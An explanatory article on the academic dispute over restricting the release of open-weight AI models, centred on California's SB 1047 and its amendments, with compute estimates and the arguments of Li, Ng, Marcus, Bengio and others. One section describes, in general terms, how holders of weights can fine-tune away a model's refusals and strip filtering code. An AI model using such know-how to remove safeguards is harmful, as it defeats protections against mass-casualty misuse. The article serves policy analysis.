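# Academic opposition to safety-based restrictions on releasing AI models

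## Open models, release restrictions and the parties to the dispute

Since 2023, governments in California, Brussels and Washington have considered rules on how developers may release powerful AI models, and have adopted some. The rules mainly aim to prevent severe harm, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Many university researchers opposed them, largely because they study and build on models that anyone can download and feared that developers would stop releasing them. Other academics, including some of the best-known people in the field, wanted the rules. Most of the dispute is about who besides the developer may have a copy of the file of numbers that training a model produces.

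### From closed to fully open

Those numbers are the model's weights. A language model turns text into more text by a very long calculation, and the weights are the learned quantities in that calculation. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write medical notes.

Anthropic's Claude Fable models are closed. Customers send text to a service and get text back, but the company keeps the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of access to closed models: a developer may give outsiders no access, offer the model through an app, let other people's programs send it requests, or let customers fine-tune it without handing over the weights.

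Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model. By early November 2026 its weights were on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Anyone may download them, but the model is too large to run on a laptop. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts it in the "3T class", meaning it has roughly three trillion parameters (here, the same thing as weights).

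The newest fully open-source example is Olmicro, a family of five small models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released on 30 November 2026. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the release includes the training data, the code, the evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights taken during training. With these, researchers can find the point at which a model gained an ability, or restart training from that point with one thing changed. They can do neither with Kimi's final weights. But the largest Olmicro model has only 2.7 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as Kimi.

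People often say "open source" when they mean open-weight, and the difference matters for research. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) divide a model into datasets, code and weights, each with parts that a developer can release or withhold separately. Most developers withhold the data. Mozilla, a software organisation that campaigns for openness, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). None included the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), calls downloadable weights without the other parts "open distribution". The EU AI Act has exemptions for "free and open-source"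 models, and a model can qualify even if its training data is not released.

### What publication changes

Nobody can recall weights after strangers have downloaded them. A site such as Hugging Face can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues count that as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person will find a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere. Repairs run into the same trouble. A closed developer that finds a flaw fixes the model on its own servers, and every customer has the new version at once. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. (Closed weights can escape too, by theft or leak. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025.)

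Open-weight and closed models also differ in how easily users can remove safeguards. Developers build a model in two stages, as Meta's Llama Team describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and adds safety measures, such as refusing dangerous requests. Because the knowledge comes mostly from pre-training and the refusals from post-training, a person with the weights can train the model further to undo the refusals while keeping most of the knowledge. They can also remove any filtering code that the developer shipped with the model. Users of closed models get round refusals too, but the developer can monitor for this and close their accounts, which it can't do when someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

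Developers' most promising answer to this is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for anyone to unlock. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times as well as defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot says it removed hacking data from the model's training data before release. OpenAI tested gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, by fine-tuning them for harm itself, and reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability. It is still hard to measure how well any of these approaches holds up against a skilled attacker.

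The dispute over release restrictions would matter little if open-weight models were weak. They were once well behind closed models, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Rules written for frontier models, the most capable of the day, now have to account for weights that anyone can download.

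### Measuring a model by its training compute

Legislators must specify which models a rule covers. Most have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can reliably predict how dangerous the model will be.

The standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

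Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model it released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the tokens by the model's 405 billion parameters and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The EU AI Act sets its threshold for the most demanding duties at 10^25 operations, and President Biden's October 2023 order on AI set its own at 10^26, so the model was almost four times above the European threshold and well below the American one. By the same formula, Olmicro's largest model took roughly 8.5 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. Few models that universities train from scratch come near either threshold. The position of a university that fine-tunes someone else's large model is less clear, and a good part of the argument has been about that case.

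The estimate counts only active parameters, which matters for mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. A model's total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether a law applies. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, gives the example of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any token. Its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar total size.

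### Kinds of release restriction

Licensing is the strictest of the proposals. A developer would need a regulator's permission before releasing a model, or even before training it, much as a drug company needs approval for a medicine. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed such a scheme in September 2023. The regulator has only one chance to stop the release of open weights, because revoking the licence later does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

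Pre-release testing requirements let the developer decide whether to release a model, but oblige it to test for dangerous abilities first and sometimes to report the results or let outsiders check them. Bengio and colleagues point out that an open-weight model needs more testing than a closed one, because testers must assess both what the model can do now and what it could do after someone hostile has fine-tuned it.

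A liability rule allows the release but lets the state or an injured person sue afterwards if the developer was careless and serious harm followed. This may be a mild restriction for closed models. With an open-weight model, however, the harm may come from a version that a stranger altered, and there is no settled answer to who should then be accountable. Academics worried that developers would respond to this uncertainty by not publishing at all.

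Shutdown duties require a developer to be able to switch a model off. Developers can routinely do this with a closed model but cannot do it with weights on other people's computers, so a duty covering every copy would effectively ban publishing weights. Critics raised this objection to California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that combined testing, liability and shutdown duties for the most expensive models, and its sponsor narrowed the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

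Export controls, a part of trade law, let the US Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends a technology abroad. In January 2025 the department extended these controls to the weights of the largest closed models, exempting published weights, but it dropped the rule four months later. According to Stanford HAI, a 2026 export control order from the department went further and forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline.

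The US government has also considered measures that do not fit these categories well. Officials have discussed measures against Chinese open-weight models, which would target American users because the models' publishers are beyond the reach of American law. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), drawing on reporting by Axios, lists the options as the Entity List (a trade blacklist), limits on government purchasing, and security warnings. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, writes that an outright ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because people can download the files. For American closed models, the government has focused on access instead. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that sources told CNBC the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models,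 though a White House official denied that it approves releases.

The lightest condition is disclosure, under which a developer may release any model as long as it publishes its safety plans and reports serious incidents. California adopted roughly this approach in SB 53, the law that followed SB 1047.

### The parties

Academics were on both sides of the dispute, though the press often described the debate over SB 1047 as academics against safety advocates. "Safety advocates" here means people who seek rules mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, and some of the most prominent are professors. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Stuart Russell of Berkeley all supported SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University who was also Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, opposed it.

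The split predates the bill. Basdevant and colleagues cite a September 2023 paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, for the view that restricting access to open models is an important way to reduce risk. They contrast it with a December 2023 Stanford paper by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who preferred a wider range of tools that would keep the benefits of openness. People on both sides still work together. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, Hinton and Russell advised on it, and Seger, Bommasani and Kapoor helped to write it. Working together was presumably easier because the report recommends no policy.

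Groups with more money or more votes than the academics have also taken sides. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, co-sponsored SB 1047, and the Future of Life Institute has campaigned for limits since early 2023. Mozilla and Hugging Face defend open release on principle. Companies also have commercial reasons to defend it. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than twenty others signed an open letter warning Washington against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, according to Stanford HAI. The developers of closed models have never formed a bloc. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

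### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- July 2023: Meta releases the weights of Llama 2 and allows most commercial use.
- September 2023: Senators Blumenthal and Hawley propose licensing for advanced AI models.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an order with reporting duties above 10^26 operations; Mozilla publishes a joint statement in defence of openness.
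- February 2024: State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- July 2024: Meta releases Llama 3.1 405B; a week later a US Commerce Department agency advises against restricting open weights for the time being.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force, and California's legislature passes SB 1047.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases the weights of R1; President Trump revokes the October 2023 order on the same day.
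- August 2025: The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply, and OpenAI releases gpt-oss.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3 and publishes its weights ten days later; in between, reports appear that the Trump administration is again considering restrictions on Chinese models.
- August 2026: The European Commission gains the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.
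- September 2026: Mozilla reports that Washington has debated a ban on open models and declined it.
- October 2026: No Chinese open-weight developer is on the Entity List over claims that it copied American models, writes Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

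## How California's SB 1047 would have reached university researchers

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so its effect on university labs has to be inferred from its text, and the answer depends on the version. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten rounds of amendments between 20 March and 22 August 2024. By September, some objections from February were no longer correct.

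State senator Scott Wiener's first draft of SB 1047, dated 7 February, was titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024). Both houses passed the final text, retitled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), at the end of August. The changes that mattered most to universities came from an Assembly committee in June and from Wiener in August.

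| | February 2024 | June 2024, after committee | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | As in June |
| Fine-tuned versions of a covered model | Always derivatives of the original | New covered models from 3 × 10^25 operations | As in June, but only if the fine-tuning costs over $10 million |
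| Shutdown duty | The model and all copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Covered models, plus derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | The same division, under a five-member board | No division; an existing agency, under a nine-member board |
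| Maximum fine | 10% of development cost, then 30% | As in February | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, and only after harm or an imminent threat |

### Which models counted

The February draft covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model likely to perform about as well as one trained on that scale in 2024, whatever it cost. This second clause would have become a problem for universities over time. Training methods improve, so a given level of performance takes less compute each year, and an ordinary academic model would eventually have matched the best models of 2024. The California Legislature's version of 16 April kept the clause in slightly narrower words.

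By June, amendments had removed the clause and added a price test. The bill now covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, a price test becomes more lenient. In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the June hearing, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that if models of that size became cheap and proved dangerous, only a new law could bring them back under the rules. They also estimated that the most advanced models of the day had taken about a tenth of the compute threshold. A month later Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which had taken more than a third of it.

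The bill dealt only with "critical harms", which it defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on that scale from a model that, acting with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it; and other harms of similar gravity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

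### What a developer had to do

Before training a covered model, the developer had to write a "safety and security protocol". It had to set out the protections, the tests for critical harm and the conditions for switching the model off. It also had to explain how the tests accounted for changes made after training, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The developer had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts redacted and give the state attorney general the full version on request.

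Before release, the developer would also have had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The bill also required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

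The bill had no exemption for research. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the July version restricted commercial and public use but did not mention private or not-for-profit use. The final text closed most of that gap by requiring the tests before any use of the model other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. A university that trained a covered model would have had to test it before using it privately to look for new drugs, even if it never published the weights.

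Committee staff described the shutdown duty as a constant worry for the open-source community, and the February wording explains why. A developer had to be able to shut down a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the custody or control of "a person". The draft did not specify which person, so it could be read to include strangers' computers, where nobody can switch off published weights.

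The June committee limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", but did not add the same limit to the words "a covered model". Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in open-source AI companies, objected in a letter to Wiener on 2 August that every covered model still needed a kill switch, whether or not the developer controlled it. But the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy on a professor's server was probably already outside the duty. By 22 August the definition covered only "a covered model controlled by a developer", which removed the doubt.

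The older reading of the bill persisted after it was amended. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, a September interview, law professor Mark Lemley argued that companies releasing open-source code could not track changes to it or ensure that an "off switch" worked. The final text did not require them to do so for copies outside their control. Lemley's more general point, that compliance would still be a significant burden for these companies, is stronger.

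Legislators had more trouble deciding who was responsible for a model after someone else modified it. In February, the bill counted every fine-tuned version as a derivative, however extensive the retraining. The original developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place to stop people from turning the model into something that caused a critical harm. A draft from early June moved responsibility to the fine-tuner once the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original training compute. The committee replaced this threshold with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations.

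Staff acknowledged that this rule was weak. It left the original developer responsible for other people's fine-tuning up to almost a third of the compute that makes a model covered, and they wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". They cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, which they put at roughly 200,000 tokens. A stranger could do that very cheaply, and the company that published the weights would still be responsible for the result.

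Early versions of SB 1047 exempted a developer from most duties if it certified before training that the model would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. In June, a committee removed the exemption, so developers had to meet the full duties for every covered model.

In August Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Reasonable assurance required a developer to give grounds for believing that its model was safe. Reasonable care required it to act as a reasonable person would have in its place, which is the ordinary test for negligence in American law. Courts were to consider how good the safety plan was, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.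 A developer that did well on these points would have had a decent defence even if its model caused harm it had not foreseen.

**Enforcement.** The attorney general could sue for fines, damages and court orders. The August amendments softened enforcement considerably, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. Officers no longer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and the bill no longer listed deleting a model among the remedies. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the largest fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

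The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, summarised the bill's enforcement as fines if carelessness led to critical harm and court orders otherwise. The bill's text was a little harsher, because it allowed fines for violations that resulted in bodily harm, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety.

Wiener also dropped the Frontier Model Division, the proposed regulator, which would have received developers' certifications, charged fees, accredited auditors and, from 2027, reset the compute thresholds. The power to reset thresholds moved to California's existing Government Operations Agency, whose regulations would have needed approval from a board with two academic AI experts and one member from the open-source community. Because an agency could still have changed the compute thresholds, removing the regulator protected universities less than the bill's dollar amounts did,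 which no agency could have lowered.

### The direct route: a university as developer

Under the bill's final text, a university would have counted as a developer if it trained a covered model from scratch, or if it fine-tuned an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

Training a model from scratch with 10^26 operations was out of reach for university labs. A lab with 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard for AI training in 2024, would have needed about 26 years with the chips running at 40% of their peak speed.

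Fine-tuning is what academics actually do with large models, so it is the better test. Suppose the same lab fine-tunes a 405-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens, which is a lot of text for the purpose. The standard estimate gives:

6 × 405 billion parameters × 1 billion tokens ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 operations

SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold, 3 × 10^25 operations, is about 12,000 times the computing the lab would need to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens. The lab would finish that job in under six hours, and it would cost about $2,400 at the price implied by the bill's thresholds ($100 million for 10^26 operations). To reach the fine-tuning threshold, the lab would have to use some 12 trillion tokens, about four-fifths of what Meta used to train the model.

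Even this overstates the exposure, because the fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, was not covered, so a lab could have fine-tuned it indefinitely without triggering the rule.

Under the July version, the main duties fell on developers, and a person who fine-tuned a model became a developer only above the compute threshold. But Andreessen Horowitz claimed in its letter that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, because the definition of a derivative set no minimum amount of modification.

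Researchers had a better reason to worry in July, when the bill would have let the Frontier Model Division lower the fine-tuning threshold starting in 2027. The committee's own analysis suggested that the division might do so if evidence emerged that very little fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe. A threshold set on that basis might well have covered academic work, but the $10 million floor removed that danger. Calvin added that compute used by earlier fine-tuners would not count against a later one, which matters for open models with a long and poorly documented history.

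Two smaller points also reduced universities' exposure. The bill defined a "person" through a list that ended with "any other nongovernmental organization", so Stanford was clearly covered, but a state university such as Berkeley may not have been. A court might still have decided that Berkeley was covered, because the University of California is legally a corporation and the list included corporations. The separate duties for operators of computing clusters, such as checking customers' identities, applied only to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that would take roughly 100,000 H100s at the precision commonly used for training, far more than any campus had.

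As it stood in September 2024, SB 1047 would have directly regulated almost no university researchers. It would not have applied to a professor's ordinary fine-tuning project.

### The indirect route: a company that stops publishing

Universities could still lose access to models made by others. A company that wanted to publish the weights of a model above the threshold would have to consider what other people might do with them. It couldn't rely on the model's refusals, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to comply. If the company thought a court might later call the remaining risk unreasonable, the cautious choice would be to offer the model only as a service. Universities would then have no weights to study or fine-tune, even though none of the bill's duties applied to them.

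The amendments that protected universities from direct regulation did not help here, and one may have made things worse. A high fine-tuning threshold frees professors from responsibility by leaving the original company responsible for more of what other people do with its model. The committee recognized this problem in June, and the $10 million floor set in August did not fix it.

The bill's final wording may have exempted the company from some duties for cheaply fine-tuned copies of its model, perhaps by accident. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy altered for less was, read literally, neither a covered model nor a derivative. But the company's safety plan still had to address fine-tuning of any size, so few corporate lawyers would have relied on this reading.

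Much of the evidence that companies would have stopped publishing their models consists of warnings from the bill's opponents. Meta's warning mattered most because the company published the largest open-weight models then made in America. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes a letter to lawmakers from Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, who wrote that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". He made this prediction before the August amendments, on behalf of a company with an interest in defeating the bill, and in the quoted passage he does not say that Meta would keep its next model closed. The California Chamber of Commerce similarly argued that holding developers liable for uses beyond their control would impede their ability to release open-source models.

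Andreessen Horowitz came closer to citing a precedent when it pointed out in its letter that Meta and Apple had just announced they would keep AI products out of the European Union because of its regulations. The Meta case is relevant because the product was a Llama model that could handle images, and Meta published its weights elsewhere. Companies do hold back open models when they dislike the legal position. But Meta objected mainly to privacy law and Apple to a competition law, so neither case shows how a company would respond to a duty to take reasonable care against mass casualties.

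Wiener answered these warnings in a letter of 1 July, which Andreessen Horowitz quotes. He said that the shutdown duty applied only to models "within the control of the developer", and that both the original drafting and later amendments protected open-source work. The firm replied that the only specific benefit it could find was a mention of tax credits, which would need a separate law. That was a fair criticism of the July text. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that by September Wiener could cite the $10 million floor and the limit on shutdown, and that he argued the bill encouraged companies to reduce risk early without unduly burdening open models. The floor helps people who fine-tune models, and the shutdown limit removes a duty developers could not have met, but neither change settles whether a company is liable for what a stranger does with its weights.

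Calvin pointed to a clause from August that made a developer liable for a harm only if its own model caused or "materially enabled" it. A company that published a model's weights was not responsible if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Wiener argued that companies could already be sued for negligence, so the bill added little. Andreessen Horowitz countered that contracts between developers and users limit such claims. But the rule it cited concerns purely financial losses, so it would not stop the family of someone killed in an attack from suing.

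The bill would therefore have discouraged the publication of some models more than others. A company whose tests showed that even a hostile fine-tuner could get little help with weapons or cyberattacks would have faced paperwork, audits and some legal uncertainty. If the tests showed that the model could give substantial help, the company would have had to keep the weights to itself, which was the purpose of the bill. The decision would have been hardest when the tests were inconclusive, and the company's lawyers would then have made the final decision. No developer had yet published weights above the 10^26 threshold when Newsom vetoed the bill, so no company ever had to make that choice.

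## The academic campaign against SB 1047 and the replies to it

In the summer of 2024, the main academic argument against SB 1047 became that companies would stop publishing weights. Most professors who opposed the bill spoke up late. Wiener had introduced it in February, and by early August it had passed the state Senate and several Assembly committees.

Andrew Ng, who teaches computer science at Stanford and founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, was an earlier critic. His *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), written after the Senate vote in May, compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for the bombs, they would shut down or make motors too weak to be useful. He concluded that legislators should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. He credited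 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, with the point that safety is a property of applications, not of models.

Ng's analogy works for a product such as a medical chatbot, because a regulator can inspect the company that sells it. It works less well for an attacker, who won't submit anything for inspection and may need only the model itself. Ng also wrote that there was no known defence against fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training, by which he meant that developers of open models could not comply with the bill. A supporter of the bill could take the same fact as a reason to keep a dangerous model's weights private.

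The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched, also objected in May and repeated its concerns when the bill reached Newsom. It warned that the bill would burden open-source development and increase reliance on proprietary systems, but did not mention university research. Its founding members and collaborators include Berkeley, Yale, Cornell and the University of Tokyo, but membership is poor evidence of what those universities thought, since the list also includes NASA, which is unlikely to have taken a position on a California bill.

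### Fei-Fei Li's op-ed and the July text

On 6 August, Fortune published *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, an op-ed by Fei-Fei Li, then co-director of Stanford HAI. Li (2024) argued that the bill would do the most damage to the public sector, universities and small technology companies. The current version of the bill, dated 3 July, still included the Frontier Model Division and the "reasonable assurance" standard, and had no $10 million floor for fine-tuning.

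Li wrote that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold both that person and the original developer liable, and that developers, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", could not predict every use. She was right that the original developer kept some responsibility for other people's changes, up to 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. But the bill concerned only critical harms and did not require perfect foresight. As Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out, it stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Budding coders would also not have counted as developers under the bill, because reaching even the fine-tuning threshold would have cost them about $30 million in computing, at the price implied by the main threshold.

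**The "kill switch".** Li warned that developers would hesitate to build on downloaded programs if they feared someone might delete them. No version of the bill could have deleted weights that people had already downloaded. Under that summer's text, courts could order the deletion of a model, but only by whoever had broken the law. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had written in June that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain an immutable kill switch.

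The shutdown wording was still unclear enough to justify some concern that companies would not publish weights at all. This is a better argument than the one in Li's op-ed. Brookings attributes roughly this argument to her, and so hesitates to call her claim a misrepresentation.

Li called the bill a "death knell" for academic AI because students learn by studying open-weight models. The bill would not have taken away any model they were already using. Llama 3.1 405B, which was two weeks old when she wrote, fell below the threshold. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* opposed the bill but acknowledged that it would not ban any existing open-source model, predicting instead a gradual phasing out near the frontier. Any loss to universities would have come later, from models that companies chose not to publish. Li did not name a research project that would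 have had to stop. She also called for more public investment in AI without mentioning that the bill provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

According to Li, the bill covered models that used a certain amount of computing power "or" cost $100 million to train, but a model had to meet both conditions. She acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold but warned that universities would cross it if public investment grew enough, which would mean spending more than $100 million on computing for a single model. A national research programme might do this one day, but Li did not explain why a model of that size would be safer in a university than in a company. She had better grounds for calling the threshold arbitrary, since nobody knew at what scale models would become dangerous.

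Li found it "most alarming" that SB 1047 did not address bias or deepfakes, but the legislature was considering separate bills on both.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who supported the bill, replied to Li in an open letter. He wrote that the bill required only reasonable safeguards against severe harms, and that the shutdown duty, as he understood it, did not cover open models outside the developer's control. He added that companies that could afford a $100 million training run were "not exactly 'little-tech'". He also noted that Li said she favoured AI governance but proposed nothing to deal with weapons of mass destruction or large cyberattacks. She had offered only to work with Wiener on a different law.

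Marcus was right about which developers the bill covered, but he did not address whether professors and small companies would lose access to large companies' models. That was the part of Li's case that the July text did not refute.

### Researchers' statements and an open letter

In the same week, University of California researchers signed a statement against the bill. According to CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce, they included faculty, postdocs and graduate students from seven campuses: Berkeley, Davis, Los Angeles, Riverside, San Diego, Santa Barbara and Santa Cruz. Postdocs and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California also signed. CalChamber did not give the number of signatories, so its account does not show how common opposition was on any campus.

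The signatories described their perspective as "researcher-centric". They argued that the bill would harm research by discouraging companies from releasing open models, and that its protections for open-weight models were only "near-term carve outs". The second objection was sound until Wiener added the $10 million floor later that month.

They also objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment". If nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model is, a developer can't know whether it has complied with the bill or whether its model is safe to publish. Opponents saw this uncertainty as a reason not to legislate yet, while supporters saw it as a reason to require testing.

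A group of Caltech researchers also wrote against the bill. Brookings quotes them as calling the confidence the bill required "virtually impossible", and replies that they overstated what the bill's standard of reasonable assurance meant.

By mid-September, the *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* listed 228 names, though at least four people appeared twice. Nine signed as professors, including Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia of Berkeley, Surya Ganguli of Stanford, and Yann LeCun, who gave his New York University title rather than his job at Meta. About a dozen more were students or other university staff. Most of the rest were founders, executives, investors and engineers.

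The letter concentrated on innovation and small business, while the professors' individual comments were more about research. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would "kill open-source development of models", which he considered essential for AI research, including safety research. Ganguli wanted the state to regulate uses and not make people afraid to release open models. William Wang of UC Santa Barbara claimed that the bill would divert resources from core academic programmes. It is hard to see how, since no university was training a covered model and the bill sought to place CalCompute within the University of California.

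Some defenders of open models wanted changes to the bill more than its defeat. In a letter to Wiener on 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) said that they supported responsible development and appreciated his team's willingness to talk, but that the bill needed significant improvement to avoid harming the open-source community. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that publishes its own models.

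### The professors in favour

The day after Li's op-ed, four senior academics wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses in support of the bill. They called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, was hard to dismiss as an enemy of openness because he had founded Creative Commons, whose licences let people share their work freely.

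They expected the next generation of models to bring growing risks of attacks on infrastructure, dangerous weapons and autonomous systems that escape human direction. Some of these risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades", they wrote. They did not claim to know exactly what would happen or when, but argued that the risks were probable enough to justify testing and precautions. They said companies could not be trusted to take precautions voluntarily because they had "massive incentives to do otherwise". In an email to TIME, Bengio blamed the race for market share and profit.

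They called the bill light-touch because it had no licensing scheme, did not require developers to get permission before training or release, and did not impose strict liability, which would have made a company pay for a catastrophe even if it had been careful. All this was accurate. They also wrote that the bill relied on companies' own assessments of risk. That slightly understated its requirements, because the text at that time would have required certificates from outside auditors starting in 2028.

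The four professors had a good answer to the claim that start-ups would leave California. The bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based, and only to models costing more than $100 million to train. The professors particularly praised the bill's protections for employees who report safety problems. They argued that California had to act because Congress was gridlocked.

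One of their arguments was that if the risks were science fiction, companies should have no objection to being accountable for them. This argument was weak because a company can object to audits, paperwork and lawsuits even if the feared disaster never happens.

More seriously, their letter did not mention open-weight models or university research. They defended the bill against investors who called the risks imaginary and against predictions that companies would leave. A professor who accepted everything in the letter could still have worried about losing access to the next Llama model.

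### From the universities to Congress

Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose and was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She repeated the claims about liability and kill switches, and predicted that developers would stop releasing open models in response. She wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system whose developer "could pull the plug at any time".

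Lofgren cited a paper by Kapoor and colleagues to argue that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models had caused mass casualties or helped to create weapons. That was a fair description of the record in 2024, but it was less relevant to SB 1047, which covered models larger than any then known to exist. Lofgren accepted that the dangers of publishing powerful models might justify precautions, but thought the evidence so far suggested otherwise.

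Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He wrote that the bill was "clear" that a developer had no duty to shut down a model after open-sourcing it, but the legislature did not add the wording that made this clear until 22 August. He answered the complaint about deepfakes and discrimination by listing nine other bills before the legislature, which considers such proposals separately. He also cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected that AI models would soon be able to create novel pathogens.

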